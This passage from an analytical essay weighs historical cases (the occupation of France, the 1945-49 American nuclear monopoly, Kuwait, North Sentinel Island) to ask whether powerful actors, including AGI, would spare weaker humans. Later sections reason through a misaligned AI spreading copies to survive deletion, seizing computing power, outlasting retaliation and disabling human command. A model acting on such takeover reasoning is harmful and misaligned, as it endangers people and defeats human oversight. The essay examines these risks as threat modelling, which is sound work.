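The United States would not even lose a trading partner by taking over Mexico. Owners anywhere would keep adding AGIs until one more produced only as much as it cost to run. The number of AGIs in Mexico would therefore depend on the country's resources, whoever owned them, so under American rule Mexico would soon have about as many workers as before and could trade about as much.

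The French case suggests correcting the first half of this argument, because an occupier can take much of people's income even though the people themselves are hard to steal. In 1943 Germany took more than half of French output. That is more than the 40 that property earns in the example, so some of it must have come from French labour. Germany could take this much only because the French were alive, at work and governed by officials who collected the money. AGI would remove the occupier's reason to maintain those conditions.

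It would also weaken several of Brooks's arguments. An invader could run captured factories with copies of its own AGI, so it would not matter much if skilled workers fled. If its own machines did the research, it would not need to reassure human investors either. His point about production being spread across countries would still hold, because a captured chip factory is of little use without supplies from abroad.

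The post assumes that property is easy to take intact. Farmland and ore are, but defenders could wreck a data centre or erase its software before losing it. The example also assumes the United States would win easily, although Mexico would have its own AGIs to fight with. That assumption is more reasonable for a misaligned AI fighting humans who have no comparable machines on their side.

According to the post, the most valuable sites might be on the sea floor, which is uninhabited and has geothermal energy, ores and plenty of water for cooling. If so, an AI would have somewhat less reason to fight over the land where people live, at least until it had used the better sites.

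### Whether AI would make occupation cheaper

Writers on conquest were already arguing in the 1990s about whether information technology helps the occupier or the occupied. Stephen Van Evera thought a modern economy needed computers, photocopiers, foreign travel and a free press. Because these also spread subversive ideas, he argued, an occupier would have to ban them and so ruin the economy it had come to exploit. Liberman replied that cameras, tiny microphones and computerised records are also excellent for watching people. Brooks, who describes the exchange, found Liberman's reply persuasive.

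AI strengthens Liberman's side of the argument. Recording everyone was of little use when the police had too few people to listen, but software can now do that work. Occupiers have also always depended on people who could refuse to cooperate or change sides, such as the French bankers and officials who collected Germany's money and the colonial conscripts who fought many of France's wars. Armed machines would reduce that dependence, and the cost of a rich country's garrisons would no longer depend on its wages (see the last row of the table above).

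But the side with better technology has often failed to win this kind of war. France had much better weapons than its opponents in Indochina and Algeria but lost both territories. The Americans later failed in Vietnam, and the Soviet Union failed in Afghanistan in the 1980s. More firepower did not help their soldiers identify which villagers were guerrillas. In each case the stronger side was also fighting for something it could do without, and eventually decided it wasn't worth more fighting.

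Automated surveillance might solve the problem of finding the guerrillas, and an army of machines would have no casualties to upset voters. We can't tell from these wars how much difference that would make, because nobody fought them with such tools. People could still hide, sabotage power lines and work badly on purpose. That would raise the cost of ruling them, but it would matter much less to an AI that had no use for their work and wanted to get rid of them.

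## The American nuclear monopoly of 1945 to 1949

The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 until August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its first bomb, so no country could retaliate in kind against an American atomic attack during those years. American officers expected the Soviets to have atomic weapons before long, which gave the United States a reason for preventive war. If only fear of nuclear retaliation restrained nuclear powers, we would expect the United States to have attacked the Soviet Union during those years, or at least threatened to.

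### A small stockpile

At first the United States had very few nuclear weapons. The lower figures in the table come from the U.S. Department of Energy (1993), and the higher ones come from Gartner's *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons*, part of a collection of American historical statistics.

| Year | Warheads, Department of Energy | Warheads, Gartner |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 6 |
| 1946 | 9 | 11 |
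| 1947 | 13 | 32 |
| 1948 | 50 | 110 |
| 1949 | 170 | 235 |
| 1950 | 299 | 369 |

According to the U.S. Department of Energy, the entire U.S. nuclear stockpile in 1948 had the explosive power of 1.25 million tons of TNT, which a single hydrogen bomb could later match. The department's *Transparency in the U.S. Nuclear Weapons Stockpile* (2024) reports that the stockpile peaked at 31,255 warheads in 1967.

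### What the war plans expected

*Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950* (Gentile, 2000) describes how the military planned to use these weapons. The first plan, Pincher (1946), called for bombers to fly from Britain, Egypt and India to destroy Soviet transport, oil and arms factories. The planners of its successor, Broiler, saw civilian suffering as an added benefit. Those who drew up a third plan, Crankshaft, considered attacking civilians directly to break their will, but dropped the idea because they didn't know whether this would work.

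Trojan, the war plan in force in early 1949, called for 133 atomic bombs (Burr, 2020, *A Short Documentary History of U.S. Nuclear Posture during the Cold War*), more than the United States had owned the year before on either count in the table. A committee of officers from all three services expected the attack on 70 cities to kill up to 2.7 million of the 28 million people living there, injure another 4 million and destroy 30 to 40 per cent of Soviet industry (Harmon, Rice and colleagues, 1949, *Evaluation of Effect on Soviet War Effort*). The committee did not expect the attack to make the Soviet Union surrender. It thought that most Soviet citizens would probably become more willing to fight, and that the army could still advance quickly into Western Europe and the Middle East, though fuel shortages would later slow it down.

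This was the best case, because the committee was told to assume that every bomb would reach its target. Rocky Flats Facts' *America's Plans for War Against the Soviet Union, 1945-1950* summarises a study of a later plan with 220 targets. According to the study, the Air Force would lose a third of its strike force in hitting 80 per cent of them, and the bombing programme as a whole was not feasible.

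### Who wanted to strike first

Some officers wanted to attack anyway. Gentile quotes a classified 1948 memo in which Admiral Ralph Ofstie argued for a preventive war fought largely with nuclear weapons. A board that had studied the atomic tests at Bikini reported in December 1947 that the United States must be ready to attack before an enemy could do it significant damage. The Joint Chiefs of Staff forwarded this report to President Harry Truman with the relevant paragraphs in brackets and acknowledged that the decision was political.

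The best-known public calls for preventive war came in 1950, after the monopoly had ended but while the Soviets still had few bombs. General Orvil Anderson, who ran the Air War College, lost his post for recommending it in an interview. Navy Secretary Francis Matthews said in a speech that the country should be willing to start a war to compel cooperation for peace. The mathematician John von Neumann, a founder of game theory, reportedly said that year, "If you say why not bomb them tomorrow, I say why not today?"

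The British philosopher Bertrand Russell's position is less clear. *Bertrand Russell and Preventive War* (Perkins, 1994) quotes a private letter of September 1945 in which Russell wrote that an American war on Russia, followed by a world empire, could save the world, but that he "should not dream of advocating" it. But in a speech in December 1947, he proposed an alliance that would give Russia an ultimatum to join on its terms or face war. He said he was inclined to think Russia would give in.

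Russell had become more pessimistic by May 1948. Walter Marseille had sent him a paper proposing compulsory inspection, and Russell (1948) wrote to him that Western Europe would lose its cities and its educated people in a war. He continued, "Even at such a price, I think war would be worth while." Later in the letter he wrote, "I do not think the Russians will yield without war."

That November, newspapers reported that Russell had called for an immediate attack in a talk at Westminster School. He denied it in a letter to The Times, *Lord Russell's Address* (Russell, 1948), and explained that he wanted the democracies to be ready to use force if Russia refused all compromise. But the meeting's organiser supported a journalist's recollection that Russell had advocated a pre-emptive nuclear attack (Sibthorp, 1970, *Philosophic doubt*). According to The Spectator (1996), when a BBC interviewer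 asked Russell in 1959 whether he had advocated a preventive war against communism, he replied, "It's entirely true, and I don't repent of it."

Perkins concludes that Russell never recommended war without first giving the Soviets a chance to accept international control of atomic energy, and that the letter to Marseille is the only place where he both supported the threat and expected it to fail. David Blitz, another Russell scholar, prefers the term "conditional threat of war" to "preventive war". Perkins replied that the label matters little so long as people understand the condition. The letter does show that in 1948 Russell accepted a war that he thought likely and expected to do great harm to Western Europe.

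### Why the United States held back

The Soviet army was a deterrent even without nuclear weapons. It could not reach the United States, but it could occupy Western Europe, which the United States wanted to protect. Strategists told Russell that neither air power nor atomic bombs could stop the army before the English Channel. *NSC 68*, a National Security Council policy review that Truman's advisers completed in April 1950, used the same argument against starting a war. It concluded that an atomic attack would not by itself force the Soviets to surrender and would leave them able to dominate most or all of Europe and Asia.

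American leaders also knew too little. Harmon and colleagues had limited information about how much military equipment the Soviets had stored or where, so they could not say how soon bombing would stop an advance. The larger mistake was about how long the monopoly would last. The strategists whose views Russell reported in May 1948 expected that in a few years the West would be stronger and Russia would still have no bomb. The Soviets tested one about fifteen months after his letter, far sooner than Washington had thought possible, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *NSC-68 and the Dawn of the Cold War*. A government tempted by preventive war can easily miss its chance if it thinks it has plenty of time.

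Officials also raised moral objections. In July 1948 the armed services asked Truman for custody of the bombs, which a civilian commission held. He refused. Burr quotes the diary of the commission's chairman, David Lilienthal, in which Truman told them that the bomb "isn't a military weapon" because it killed women, children and unarmed people. *NSC 68* called a surprise attack "repugnant to many Americans" and predicted that many people in allied countries, especially in Western Europe, would doubt that the war was just, which would make it harder to build a stable peace after victory.

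It is hard to say how much these objections mattered by themselves. Truman had approved the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and every war plan he inherited or received relied on atomic bombs. He rejected preventive war outright in his memoirs, but Gentile warns that Truman was applying later ideas about deterrence to the late 1940s. Lilienthal's diary is better evidence because he wrote it at the time. *NSC 68* came after the Soviet test, though its main military argument would have applied just as well a year earlier.

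Any one of these reasons might have been enough, so the case doesn't show how much goodwill mattered. It does suggest that goodwill is more effective when the person who has it controls the weapons. Sir George Murray could not stop shepherds in Tasmania from killing, but nobody could drop an atomic bomb without Truman's approval. The case also isn't a test of how the strong treat the helpless, because the Soviet Union had one of the world's largest armies.

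### What deterrence explains

Nuclear deterrence helps explain why nuclear powers have avoided all-out war with each other since the monopoly ended. In a passage of *NSC 68* reprinted by Air & Space Forces Magazine, American planners named 200 Soviet bombs as the critical number, because 100 explosions on American targets would seriously damage the country. In 1952 analysts at RAND, the Air Force's research organisation, studied the coming hydrogen bomb. Burr quotes their conclusion that if both sides used such weapons against cities, it would amount to national suicide.

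Deterrence of this kind cannot explain the survival of countries like Burundi, because only nine countries have nuclear weapons and many poor ones have no nuclear-armed ally. Burr points out that nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945. The United States lost in Vietnam and the Soviet Union lost in Afghanistan without using one. Fear of a wider war may have helped deter them, since their opponents had foreign backers, but neither opponent had nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

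Rivalry between nuclear powers may also protect countries that have neither weapons nor allies, because an invasion could draw in a rival. Suppose an invader would gain 8 units from seizing a poor country, but the invasion has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a nuclear war in which the invader would lose 100,000. The expected loss is 100 units, which far exceeds the gain, so even this small risk would be enough to deter the invasion.

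But the rival has to care enough about the poor country to create that risk. *NSC 68* said that the United States lacked the forces to stop small Soviet advances where they happened, and would have to choose between total war and "ineffectual protests and half measures". An invader who expects only protests has little to fear. Rivalry can also bring war to countries that the great powers would otherwise ignore, since each wants to keep the other from gaining an ally.

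For some years after the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, no power was likely to risk war with the United States over a country like Burundi. Such countries generally kept their independence anyway, which suggests that rivalry between great powers had not been their main protection. This is a rough test, because Russia kept its nuclear weapons and the United States may still have worried about how it would react.

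### Whether a lead in AI could bring back a monopoly

A country with much better AI than its rivals might be able to attack them without fear of retaliation. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that its lead would have to produce a very sudden jump in military power, because other countries could keep up or interfere if progress were gradual. They add that the AI would have to defeat the rivals' nuclear forces. A country with only better drones and factories would still face a weaker enemy's nuclear missiles.

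Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) examines a slower route, through economic growth. Countries have recently tended to double their output about every 30 years, which leaves their relative sizes unchanged. If AGI can do all physical and mental work, a country can turn output into more workers, and a larger economy may then grow faster than a smaller one. In Forethought's formula, an economy that starts at size *Y*₀ reaches

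*Y*₀ ÷ (1 − *kY*₀*t*)

after *t* years, where *k* sets the overall speed. Suppose *k* is 0.001 and the world consists of two economies of 60 and 40. They start out growing at 6 and 4 per cent a year.

| Years | Larger economy | Smaller economy | Larger economy's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 10 | 150 | 67 | 69% |
| 15 | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| 16.5 | 6,000 | 118 | 98% |

Soon afterwards the formula gives infinite output, so it can describe only part of any real history. Forethought also notes that most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth much.

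Trade makes it harder for one country to pull ahead, because the others can pool their output and grow as a single economy. The leader therefore needs to start with more than half of the world's output, and the United States has about a quarter. But Britain's share rose eightfold during the industrial revolution. If American output grew eightfold relative to everyone else's, the ratio between them would go from 1:3 to 8:3, giving the United States roughly 70 per cent of the world's output. It would also have to replace imports such as the Dutch machines that print chips. Forethought thinks a country might accept even a brief threefold fall in output in exchange for permanent dominance.

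The objection Forethought takes most seriously is that other countries can copy what the leader invents. American companies would want to sell their AI abroad, where most of the world's factories and workers are. An American AI might teach workers in German factories to build robots, which would then build more robots in Germany. To stay ahead, a government would have to forbid much of this trade, at a cost to its own companies. Forethought thinks the most likely case is a group of allies restricting trade with authoritarian countries. A leader that already produced most of the world's output might make its position permanent by claiming resources in space, where nearly all of the Sun's energy goes.

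Forethought deliberately leaves out military responses, but the 1940s suggest they would matter a lot. *NSC 68* put American output in 1949 at $255 billion and Soviet resources at about $65 billion. For most of that year the United States had about four times the output and the only atomic bombs, yet it could not dictate terms to the Soviet Union. A country whose share of world output fell to 1 per cent could still keep the nuclear weapons it already had. Outgrowing the rest of the world would restore a nuclear monopoly only if the leading country then used its wealth to disarm everyone else.

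### Finding every hidden weapon

A nuclear power can deter an attack if enough of its weapons would survive to strike back. Strategists call this a second-strike capability, and submarines have long been the surest way to provide it. Burr describes an early American naval study which concluded that only a nuclear-powered submarine could launch missiles with "assurance of survival when deployed in small numbers".

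AI might help an attacker find submarines by combining faint signals from many sensors, track missiles on trucks, or shoot down the missiles that survived. But these methods would have to work almost perfectly. Suppose a country has 200 hidden warheads and an attacker has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each one. On average two survive, and the chance of destroying them all is 0.99²⁰⁰, or only 13 per cent. If the chance for each warhead is 99.9 per cent, the chance of destroying them all rises to 82 per cent, which still leaves the attacker with nearly a one in five risk of losing at least one city.

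This calculation assumes that each warhead survives or fails independently of the others. A cyberattack that kept the order to fire from reaching any submarine would stop all 200 at once, and a much better AI may make the most difference in this kind of attack. The attacker could hardly test the attack in advance, and the defender could authorize crews to fire if they lost contact. That would restore deterrence but make an accidental war more likely.

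Rivals might attack before anyone had such an AI. Katzke and Futerman argue that a nuclear power about to lose its deterrent would have good reason to strike the other side's data centres and chip factories, perhaps with cyberattacks or conventional missiles to try to keep the war limited. A race would avoid this danger only if the rival failed to see what was at stake, didn't know about the project or expected to win. They conclude that both sides would do better to hold back if each could check that the other was doing so.

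### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that states should deter each other from seeking dominance through AI by threatening to sabotage any project that comes close. It calls this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Zvi Mowshowitz's *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy* describes means of sabotage ranging from cyberattacks to missile strikes on data centres. Governments would try to limit any conflict by building data centres far from cities, agreeing which projects were unacceptable and allowing inspections.

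The paper describes a rough version of this arrangement as the default, because training an advanced AI takes large facilities that are hard to hide. Zvi doubts this, because the threat works only if each side believes that superintelligence is near, that its rival believes so too, and that the rival would risk war to stop it. A government could persuade itself that a new AI was just another product, which it could not do with a nuclear test. Sabotage might also delay a project by only a few months, and it would become harder as AI did more of the work and the checking. He points out that North Korea built nuclear weapons because it correctly judged that nobody would go far enough to stop it.

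The American monopoly supports his doubts even more strongly. The United States had the only atomic weapons and knew that the Soviet Union, its main rival, would eventually get the bomb, yet it did not attack the Soviet project. A strike then would have meant a war for Europe, whereas a government today might be able to damage a data centre without admitting it. But the more limited and deniable the sabotage is, the less likely it is to stop a determined rival for long.

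### Whether force can deter an AI

Deterring a misaligned AI is a different problem from deterring a government that owns one. To deter the AI, people must be able to strike something it does not want to lose, even after it has attacked them.

An AI that wants to go on existing can keep copies of itself in many places, which would protect it in the same way that large numbers protect hidden warheads. If people had a 99 per cent chance of destroying each of 200 copies, they would again have only a 13 per cent chance of destroying them all, and a single survivor could make more. The AI may not even count the deletion of a copy as a loss if the others want the same things, so a threat to kill, which would frighten a dictator, could have very little effect on it.

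Hardware is a better target for retaliation than copies of the AI, because a copy cannot run without chips, electricity and cooling, and data centres and power stations are large and hard to move. Suppose an AI controls half the world's computing power in peacetime and could seize the rest by force, but retaliation would destroy 60 per cent of the total. Attacking would leave it with 40 per cent instead of 50, so it would have a reason not to attack, whether or not it cared about its own survival.

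The strength of that reason depends on how fast the AI could rebuild. If its industry doubled every year, it would recover from 40 to 100 in about 16 months. If it doubled every month, recovery would take about 40 days. An AI with plans for the next thousand years might accept either delay because, as in the model of mass killing, the damage happens once and the gain continues. The Soviet Union could not have rebuilt nearly so fast, yet Harmon and colleagues thought it would keep fighting after losing 30 to 40 per cent of its industry.

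People would also need weapons, communications and a chain of command that the AI could not disable first. Older offline equipment might work, though someone would still have to recognise the attack and give the order. If the AI had spread into the data centres that run hospitals, banks and food deliveries, retaliation would hurt people as well, and the AI might reasonably doubt that they would retaliate. The threat would also fail if the AI expected people to destroy its hardware however it behaved, since it would then have no reason to hold back.

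## Kuwait in 1990 and the norm against conquest

In 1990 Kuwait had no nuclear weapons and no defence treaty with the United States, and Iraq overran it in about two days. It is independent today because other countries drove Iraq out. The norm against conquest seems to explain this better than deterrence or trade does, though Kuwait also had a lot of oil.

### The invasion and its reversal

Iraq owed Kuwait billions of dollars from its war with Iran in the 1980s, and accused Kuwait of pumping so much oil that the price fell. Iraqi troops crossed the border on 2 August 1990. Saddam Hussein's government first installed a puppet regime, but within a week announced that the two countries had merged, and later that month made Kuwait an Iraqi province.

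The United Nations Security Council demanded a withdrawal on the day of the invasion (Resolution 660) and banned almost all trade with Iraq four days later (Resolution 661). On 9 August all fifteen members, including Cuba, an opponent of the United States, voted to declare the annexation void (Resolution 662). They agreed less about going to war. When Resolution 678 authorised "all necessary means" in November if Iraq stayed beyond 15 January 1991, Cuba and Yemen voted against it and China abstained.

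An American-led coalition of more than thirty countries began bombing in January, and its ground attack in late February freed Kuwait in about four days. The emir returned, and Iraq eventually paid about $52 billion in compensation out of its oil revenue.

Iraq's invasion of Kuwait shows how other states may respond when a strong army attacks a country that cannot defend itself. It doesn't show how rich countries treat poor ones, because Iraq had far more people and soldiers than Kuwait but was much poorer per head. Kuwait's oil would have kept flowing whoever lived there, and Kuwait could inflict few losses on Iraq. Other countries inflicted heavy losses, but only after Iraq had attacked.

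### What the rule forbids

Hathaway and Shapiro (2025), in *Might Unmakes Right*, trace the modern rule against conquest to the Kellogg-Briand Pact of 1928, in which governments renounced war as an instrument of policy. They say the UN Charter reinforced the rule. Article 2(4) of the Charter bars the threat or use of force against any state's territorial integrity or political independence. In WashU's *Why international law forbids forcible seizure of territory* (2026), the law professor MJ Durkee explains that other states also have a duty not to recognise a seizure or help the state that made it. The Security Council can enforce the ban, but its permanent members, including Russia and the United States, can veto action against themselves.

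States obey the norm against conquest mostly for selfish reasons. Fazal writes in *The Return of Conquest?* (2022) that some don't want more territory, some fear punishment, and some powerful states value stability because disputes over land have caused so many wars. A few have absorbed the norm so thoroughly that they no longer consider breaking it.

The rule has protected borders better than governments. The Soviet Union invaded Hungary in 1956 and Vietnam invaded Cambodia in 1978, and each installed a friendly government but claimed little or no land. The United States overthrew the governments of Afghanistan and Iraq without changing their borders.

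### How far conquest declined

In *The Territorial Integrity Norm*, Zacher (2001) counted how often wars over territory since 1648 moved borders. Goettlich (2025) reprints his counts in *Territorial Integrity as an Etiquette of Thieves*.

| Period | Territorial conflicts | Conflicts that redistributed territory | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1648–1712 | 19 | 15 | 79% |
| 1713–1814 | 30 | 24 | 80% |
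| 1815–1917 | 25 | 20 | 80% |
| 1918–1945 | 18 | 16 | 89% |
| 1946–2000 | 40 | 12 | 30% |

States kept fighting over territory after 1945, but the fighting changed borders much less often. Yet by these figures, a conflict redistributed territory about once every four and a half years after 1945, the same rate as between 1648 and 1917. The decline looks steep partly because conflicts redistributed territory so often between 1918 and 1945. The risk to any one state did fall, because there are now many more states.

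Fazal counted how often states die, which she defines as formally losing control of their foreign policy to another state. Between 1816 and 1945, when there were about a third as many states as now, one died about every three years. At the same risk per state, the world today would lose about one a year. Violent deaths since 1945 have been far rarer. North Vietnam absorbed South Vietnam in 1975, Iraq held Kuwait for seven months, and Fazal also counts some occupations without annexation, such as the American ones in Afghanistan and Iraq.

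In *State Death*, Fazal found that buffer states, which lie between two rivals, were the most likely to die. She found only a weak statistical link between a state's power and its survival. But that result may understate the danger of being weak, because her data cover recognised states and so leave out many of the peoples whom empires conquered.

Smaller seizures of territory never stopped. Altman (2020), in *The Evolution of Territorial Conquest After 1945*, found, using fuller data, that attempts to take part of a country remained far more common than earlier studies had recognised. His 2026 book covers 175 attempts at conquest between 1918 and 2024, according to New Books Network's *Dan Altman, "Taking Territory"* (2026). Attackers now tend to grab a small area with few people and no garrison, then try to avoid a war. If an island is worth 2 to its owner, and the owner would lose 10 in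 a war to recover it, the owner does better to let it go, even if it would certainly win.

Altman concludes that states are more reluctant to start wars than to take land, and that conquest declined because war did. Iraq had disputes with Kuwait over two islands and an oilfield on the border. If it had seized only those, it might have kept them.

Lemke (2025), in *The Norm Against Conquest and the Survival of States*, raises a more serious doubt about whether the norm protects poor countries. Lemke looked only at the developing world and found that recognised states there were no less likely to die after 1945 than before. The risk fell only for "territorial contenders", groups that hold territory but are not recognised as states, even though the norm is supposed to protect sovereign states. One possible reason is that empires had already absorbed most of these regions, leaving few recognised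 states there to die before 1945. A review from PRIO, the Peace Research Institute Oslo, still finds that the book's results fit a society of states with rules better than a world in which only power matters.

### Other explanations for the decline

American power could also explain much of this record. The United States helped write the rule into the Charter and led the coalition that freed Kuwait, and Fazal credits it with imposing the norm on others. Some scholars credit other countries too. *Territorial conflicts on the world stage* contrasts Zacher, who stresses the role of Western democracies, with Malcolm Anderson, who stresses the role of both superpowers.

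Governments that didn't depend on Washington have also defended the rule against conquest, so American power can't be the whole explanation. Cuba did so with its vote in 1990. In February 2022, Kenya's ambassador told the Security Council that African states had accepted borders they disliked for the sake of peace. But voting for the rule is much easier than sending an army to enforce it, and only the United States could have sent half a million troops to the Gulf.

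Oil explains the rescue of Kuwait better than it explains the general decline of conquest. If oil were decisive, outsiders would rescue only countries that had it. Indonesia invaded East Timor in 1975 and stayed for 24 years. Most governments refused to recognise the annexation, but none sent an army. The comparison with Kuwait is imperfect because East Timor was a Portuguese colony whose declaration of independence few states had recognised. Oil also gives neighbours a reason to invade, so it cannot explain why they rarely do.

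Altman's data show states still seizing land worth very little. Falling returns to conquest help explain why France gave up most of its empire, but they should have made states lose interest in such land first. Altman and Lee (2022), in *Why Territorial Disputes Escalate*, find that neither the material value of territory nor ethnic ties to it can explain most attempts to seize it since 1945. They argue that attackers often want others to see them take the land, and that the cause is often officers trying to advance their careers.

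The best evidence for a norm is what winners do after a successful invasion. The Soviet Union and Vietnam did not take orders from Washington, yet neither annexed the country it had occupied. Another possible explanation is that a puppet government can take fewer resources than direct rule, as Germany found in France. To separate the two explanations, we would need cases where annexation would clearly have taken fewer resources and the winner still refused it.

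The norm may also apply to war in general, not just to taking territory. O'Mahoney (2024), in *The Ripple Effects of the Illegitimacy of War*, points out that peace treaties and declarations of war have declined along with conquest, and argues that a norm about territory does not adequately explain all three declines. If governments have come to see war itself as illegitimate, they would avoid declaring it and would refuse to recognise what others gained by it.

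### People whose own government attacks them

In 1988 Saddam's government killed tens of thousands of Kurds in northern Iraq, some of them with poison gas, and no coalition formed to stop it. Two years later, the same government seized Kuwait, and a coalition went to war to drive it out. Western countries did intervene inside Iraq to protect the Kurds after that war, but the norm against conquest did not require this. The norm therefore offers no protection against most mass killings, which happen within states.

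The norm against conquest may even make governments worse. Spruyt (2017), in *Civil Wars as Challenges to the Modern International System*, argues that territorial rules helped reduce wars between states but contributed to civil conflict in countries that became independent after 1945, partly because the rules lock in inherited borders even where these are unstable. Fazal cites Boaz Atzili's finding that secure borders free the leaders of weak states from preparing for invasion. Mobutu Sese Seko of Zaire could concentrate on enriching himself partly because he didn't need a strong army to defend his borders.

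### When a great power breaks the rule

Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 brought sanctions on Russia and weapons for Ukraine, but no coalition sent troops to drive the Russians out. Russia is much stronger than Iraq was and has nuclear weapons. In August 2025, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) thought President Vladimir Putin was close to a settlement that would leave him in control of much of the territory he had seized. In January 2026, European governments still refused to accept any of the occupation as lawful, including that of Crimea, according to the Ukrainian news agency UNIAN's *Змінити кордони силою* ("Changing borders by force"), a summary of a New York Times report. Refusing recognition may discourage other invaders, even though it doesn't return the land to Ukraine.

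The United States, which had done most to enforce the rule, also began to threaten it. In 2025 President Donald Trump refused to rule out taking Greenland and the Panama Canal by force, and said Canada would become an American state. On 3 January 2026 American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Fair Observer's *Donald Trump's Quest for Greenland and the Future of Multilateralism* (2026) notes that the forces had no UN mandate and that Trump then announced the United States would run the country. Article 2(4) protects political independence as well as territory, so it bears on the capture even though no border moved.

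Greenland is a self-governing part of Denmark, an American ally. As Trump pressed his claim in January, the European Union prepared tariffs on €93 billion of American goods, which alarmed financial markets. At Davos he ruled out using force, according to the International Bar Association's *Greenland crisis to have significant implications for international order*. The outline of a deal reportedly gave the United States sovereign bases on the island. Gehring and Hadjigeorgiou (2026) argued in *Why US Sovereign Bases in Greenland Would Violate International Law* that Denmark could not validly agree to this.

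The Greenland dispute resumed before it was settled. In early September, Liouta's *Trump's Greenland remarks test NATO unity and international law* (2026) discussed new remarks by Trump, but Denmark reached a deal with him that month. Chatham House's *Denmark's Greenland deal with Trump is a victory for diplomacy over bullying* (2026) credits Denmark with rallying support, moving the dispute out of public view and addressing the American interests behind it.

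The threat of tariffs probably worked because the United States had much to lose in trade and little need to own Greenland, where it already had defence agreements. Sanctions did not make Russia withdraw from Ukraine, which Putin evidently valued more than the lost trade. Other countries can punish a great power for conquest, but they may not be able to punish it severely enough to make it give up, and its nuclear weapons rule out a military rescue like Kuwait's.

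Scholars disagree about how much of the norm is left. Hathaway and Shapiro describe a catastrophic collapse, and *Conquests Are Back* (Fazal 2025) describes the norm as crumbling. Goettlich expects governments to change how they apply the norm rather than drop it, because almost all of them, including Russia's, still say they support it. That stated support has not kept Russia from taking Ukrainian land.

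Some arguments against annexing Greenland also implied a narrower rule against conquest. The American Conservative's *Opposing Greenland's Annexation Should Be About Sovereignty, Not Saving NATO* criticises European leaders for defending Greenland mainly as part of a loyal ally. Greenland's prime minister argued that its case differed from Venezuela's because Greenland was democratic. A rule that protects only allies or democracies would leave out many of the poorest countries.

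### Whether AIs would extend the rule to humans

Kuwait regained its independence because states stronger than Iraq wanted the rule against conquest enforced. If a much more capable AI seized people's property, those people would likewise need help from other AIs that were strong enough to stop it and had a reason to.

One argument for expecting such help is that AIs would need property and contract law among themselves. AIs with different goals would want to trade, make agreements and own things without having to guard them constantly. They could avoid fighting one another by agreeing not to steal and to jointly punish any AI that did. They would also start in an economy where human courts and registers already record who owns what.

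If AIs robbed humans, every AI would learn that property is safe only while its owner is strong. Newer AIs may keep overtaking older ones, so each AI has reason to worry about how stronger AIs will treat it later. That could lead it to defend a rule that protects humans, much as Kenya defends borders it never liked.

This argument applies only if there are several AIs with different goals. A single dominant AI would have no peers to keep rules with, and many copies with the same goals might not need property rules. Even with several AIs, the argument depends heavily on whether stealing from humans would lead AIs to steal from each other.

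Suppose the rule protects property worth 1,000 to each AI, and each could gain 50 by helping to rob humans. If the robbery would destroy the rule with probability *q*, each AI's expected loss is 1,000*q*. Each therefore does better by leaving humans alone only if *q* is above 5 per cent. If the AIs can all see that the rule covers only AIs, *q* could be close to zero.

European empires kept a similar rule among themselves. Goettlich finds that between 1815 and 1914 European states conquered no territory from one another's formally established colonies, even as they subjugated people across Africa and Asia. They treated one another as "civilised" and bound by law, and denied that status to most of the peoples they ruled. The philosopher John Stuart Mill held that no conduct towards a "barbarous people" could violate the law of nations.

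In 1898 Britain and France nearly went to war over Fashoda, a post on the upper Nile, before France withdrew. Britain claimed the area partly by right of conquest from the Sudanese state it had just defeated, yet each government went to great lengths to argue that it had not violated the other's territory. Britain could gain a legal claim to land by conquering the Sudanese, but not by conquering France.

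Strength alone did not determine which side of the line a country fell on. The empires respected the colonies of small countries such as Belgium but repeatedly took land from the much larger Ottoman Empire, even though the great powers had formally committed to its territorial integrity in 1856. A weak AI might therefore feel safe under a rule that excluded humans, as Belgium did under one that excluded the Ottomans. If so, fear of stronger AIs would give it no reason to defend people.

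Peace among strong powers can even remove a protection that weaker peoples had, as it did for Native Americans when European powers stopped needing them as allies. If AIs settled disputes among themselves by law, none of them would need human allies against the others.

AIs that traded with humans would not necessarily apply the norm against conquest to them either. Fazal found that African and Asian states with commercial treaties with the imperial powers were more likely to lose their independence than states in Latin America and the Middle East that hosted those powers' consulates and embassies. Britain signed treaties with Indian states such as Punjab but never opened diplomatic missions there, and often went on to invade. An AI could likewise honour its contracts with people while their work was useful, without accepting any duty to respect their property afterwards.

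Humans do have one advantage over the peoples whom Europeans colonised, because AIs will begin under human law instead of arriving with their own. If people and AIs owned shares in the same companies and used the same courts, stripping only the humans of their rights might disrupt the AIs' business. That would raise *q*, at least at first. But AIs could gradually move their dealings into separate companies and courts, and excluding people would then disrupt their business less.

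## North Sentinel Island and survival without power or trade

The people of North Sentinel Island have almost none of the protections that other weak societies enjoy. They live on about 60 square kilometres of forest in the Bay of Bengal and defend it with bows and spears. They sell nothing, and nobody wants to hire them. The norm against conquest doesn't cover them, because other states regard the island as part of India. India has nuclear weapons and about 1.4 billion people, and could take the island in a day with a few boatloads of police. In the bargaining model, a people in this position can keep nothing that the stronger side wants, but India leaves them alone.

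Nobody knows how many Sentinelese there are. Census officials, looking from a distance, saw 39 in 2001 and 15 in 2011. Most estimates fall between 50 and 200, and the widest range is 15 to 500.

### From gifts to non-contact

India used to seek contact with the Sentinelese. From 1967, government parties took coconuts and other gifts to the island, and in January 1991 islanders accepted coconuts from the visitors' hands for the first time. Officials ended the regular visits a few years later. Outsiders' diseases had devastated neighbouring peoples, and the Sentinelese probably had no immunity to them.

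The policy rests on a 1956 regulation that protects the islands' aboriginal tribes by reserving land for them and keeping outsiders off it. The authorities patrol the water around North Sentinel and forbid anyone to come within five nautical miles of the island. The rules can change, though. In 2018 the central government dropped a separate permit requirement for foreigners on 29 islands, including North Sentinel, to encourage tourism, although the tribal regulation still applied.

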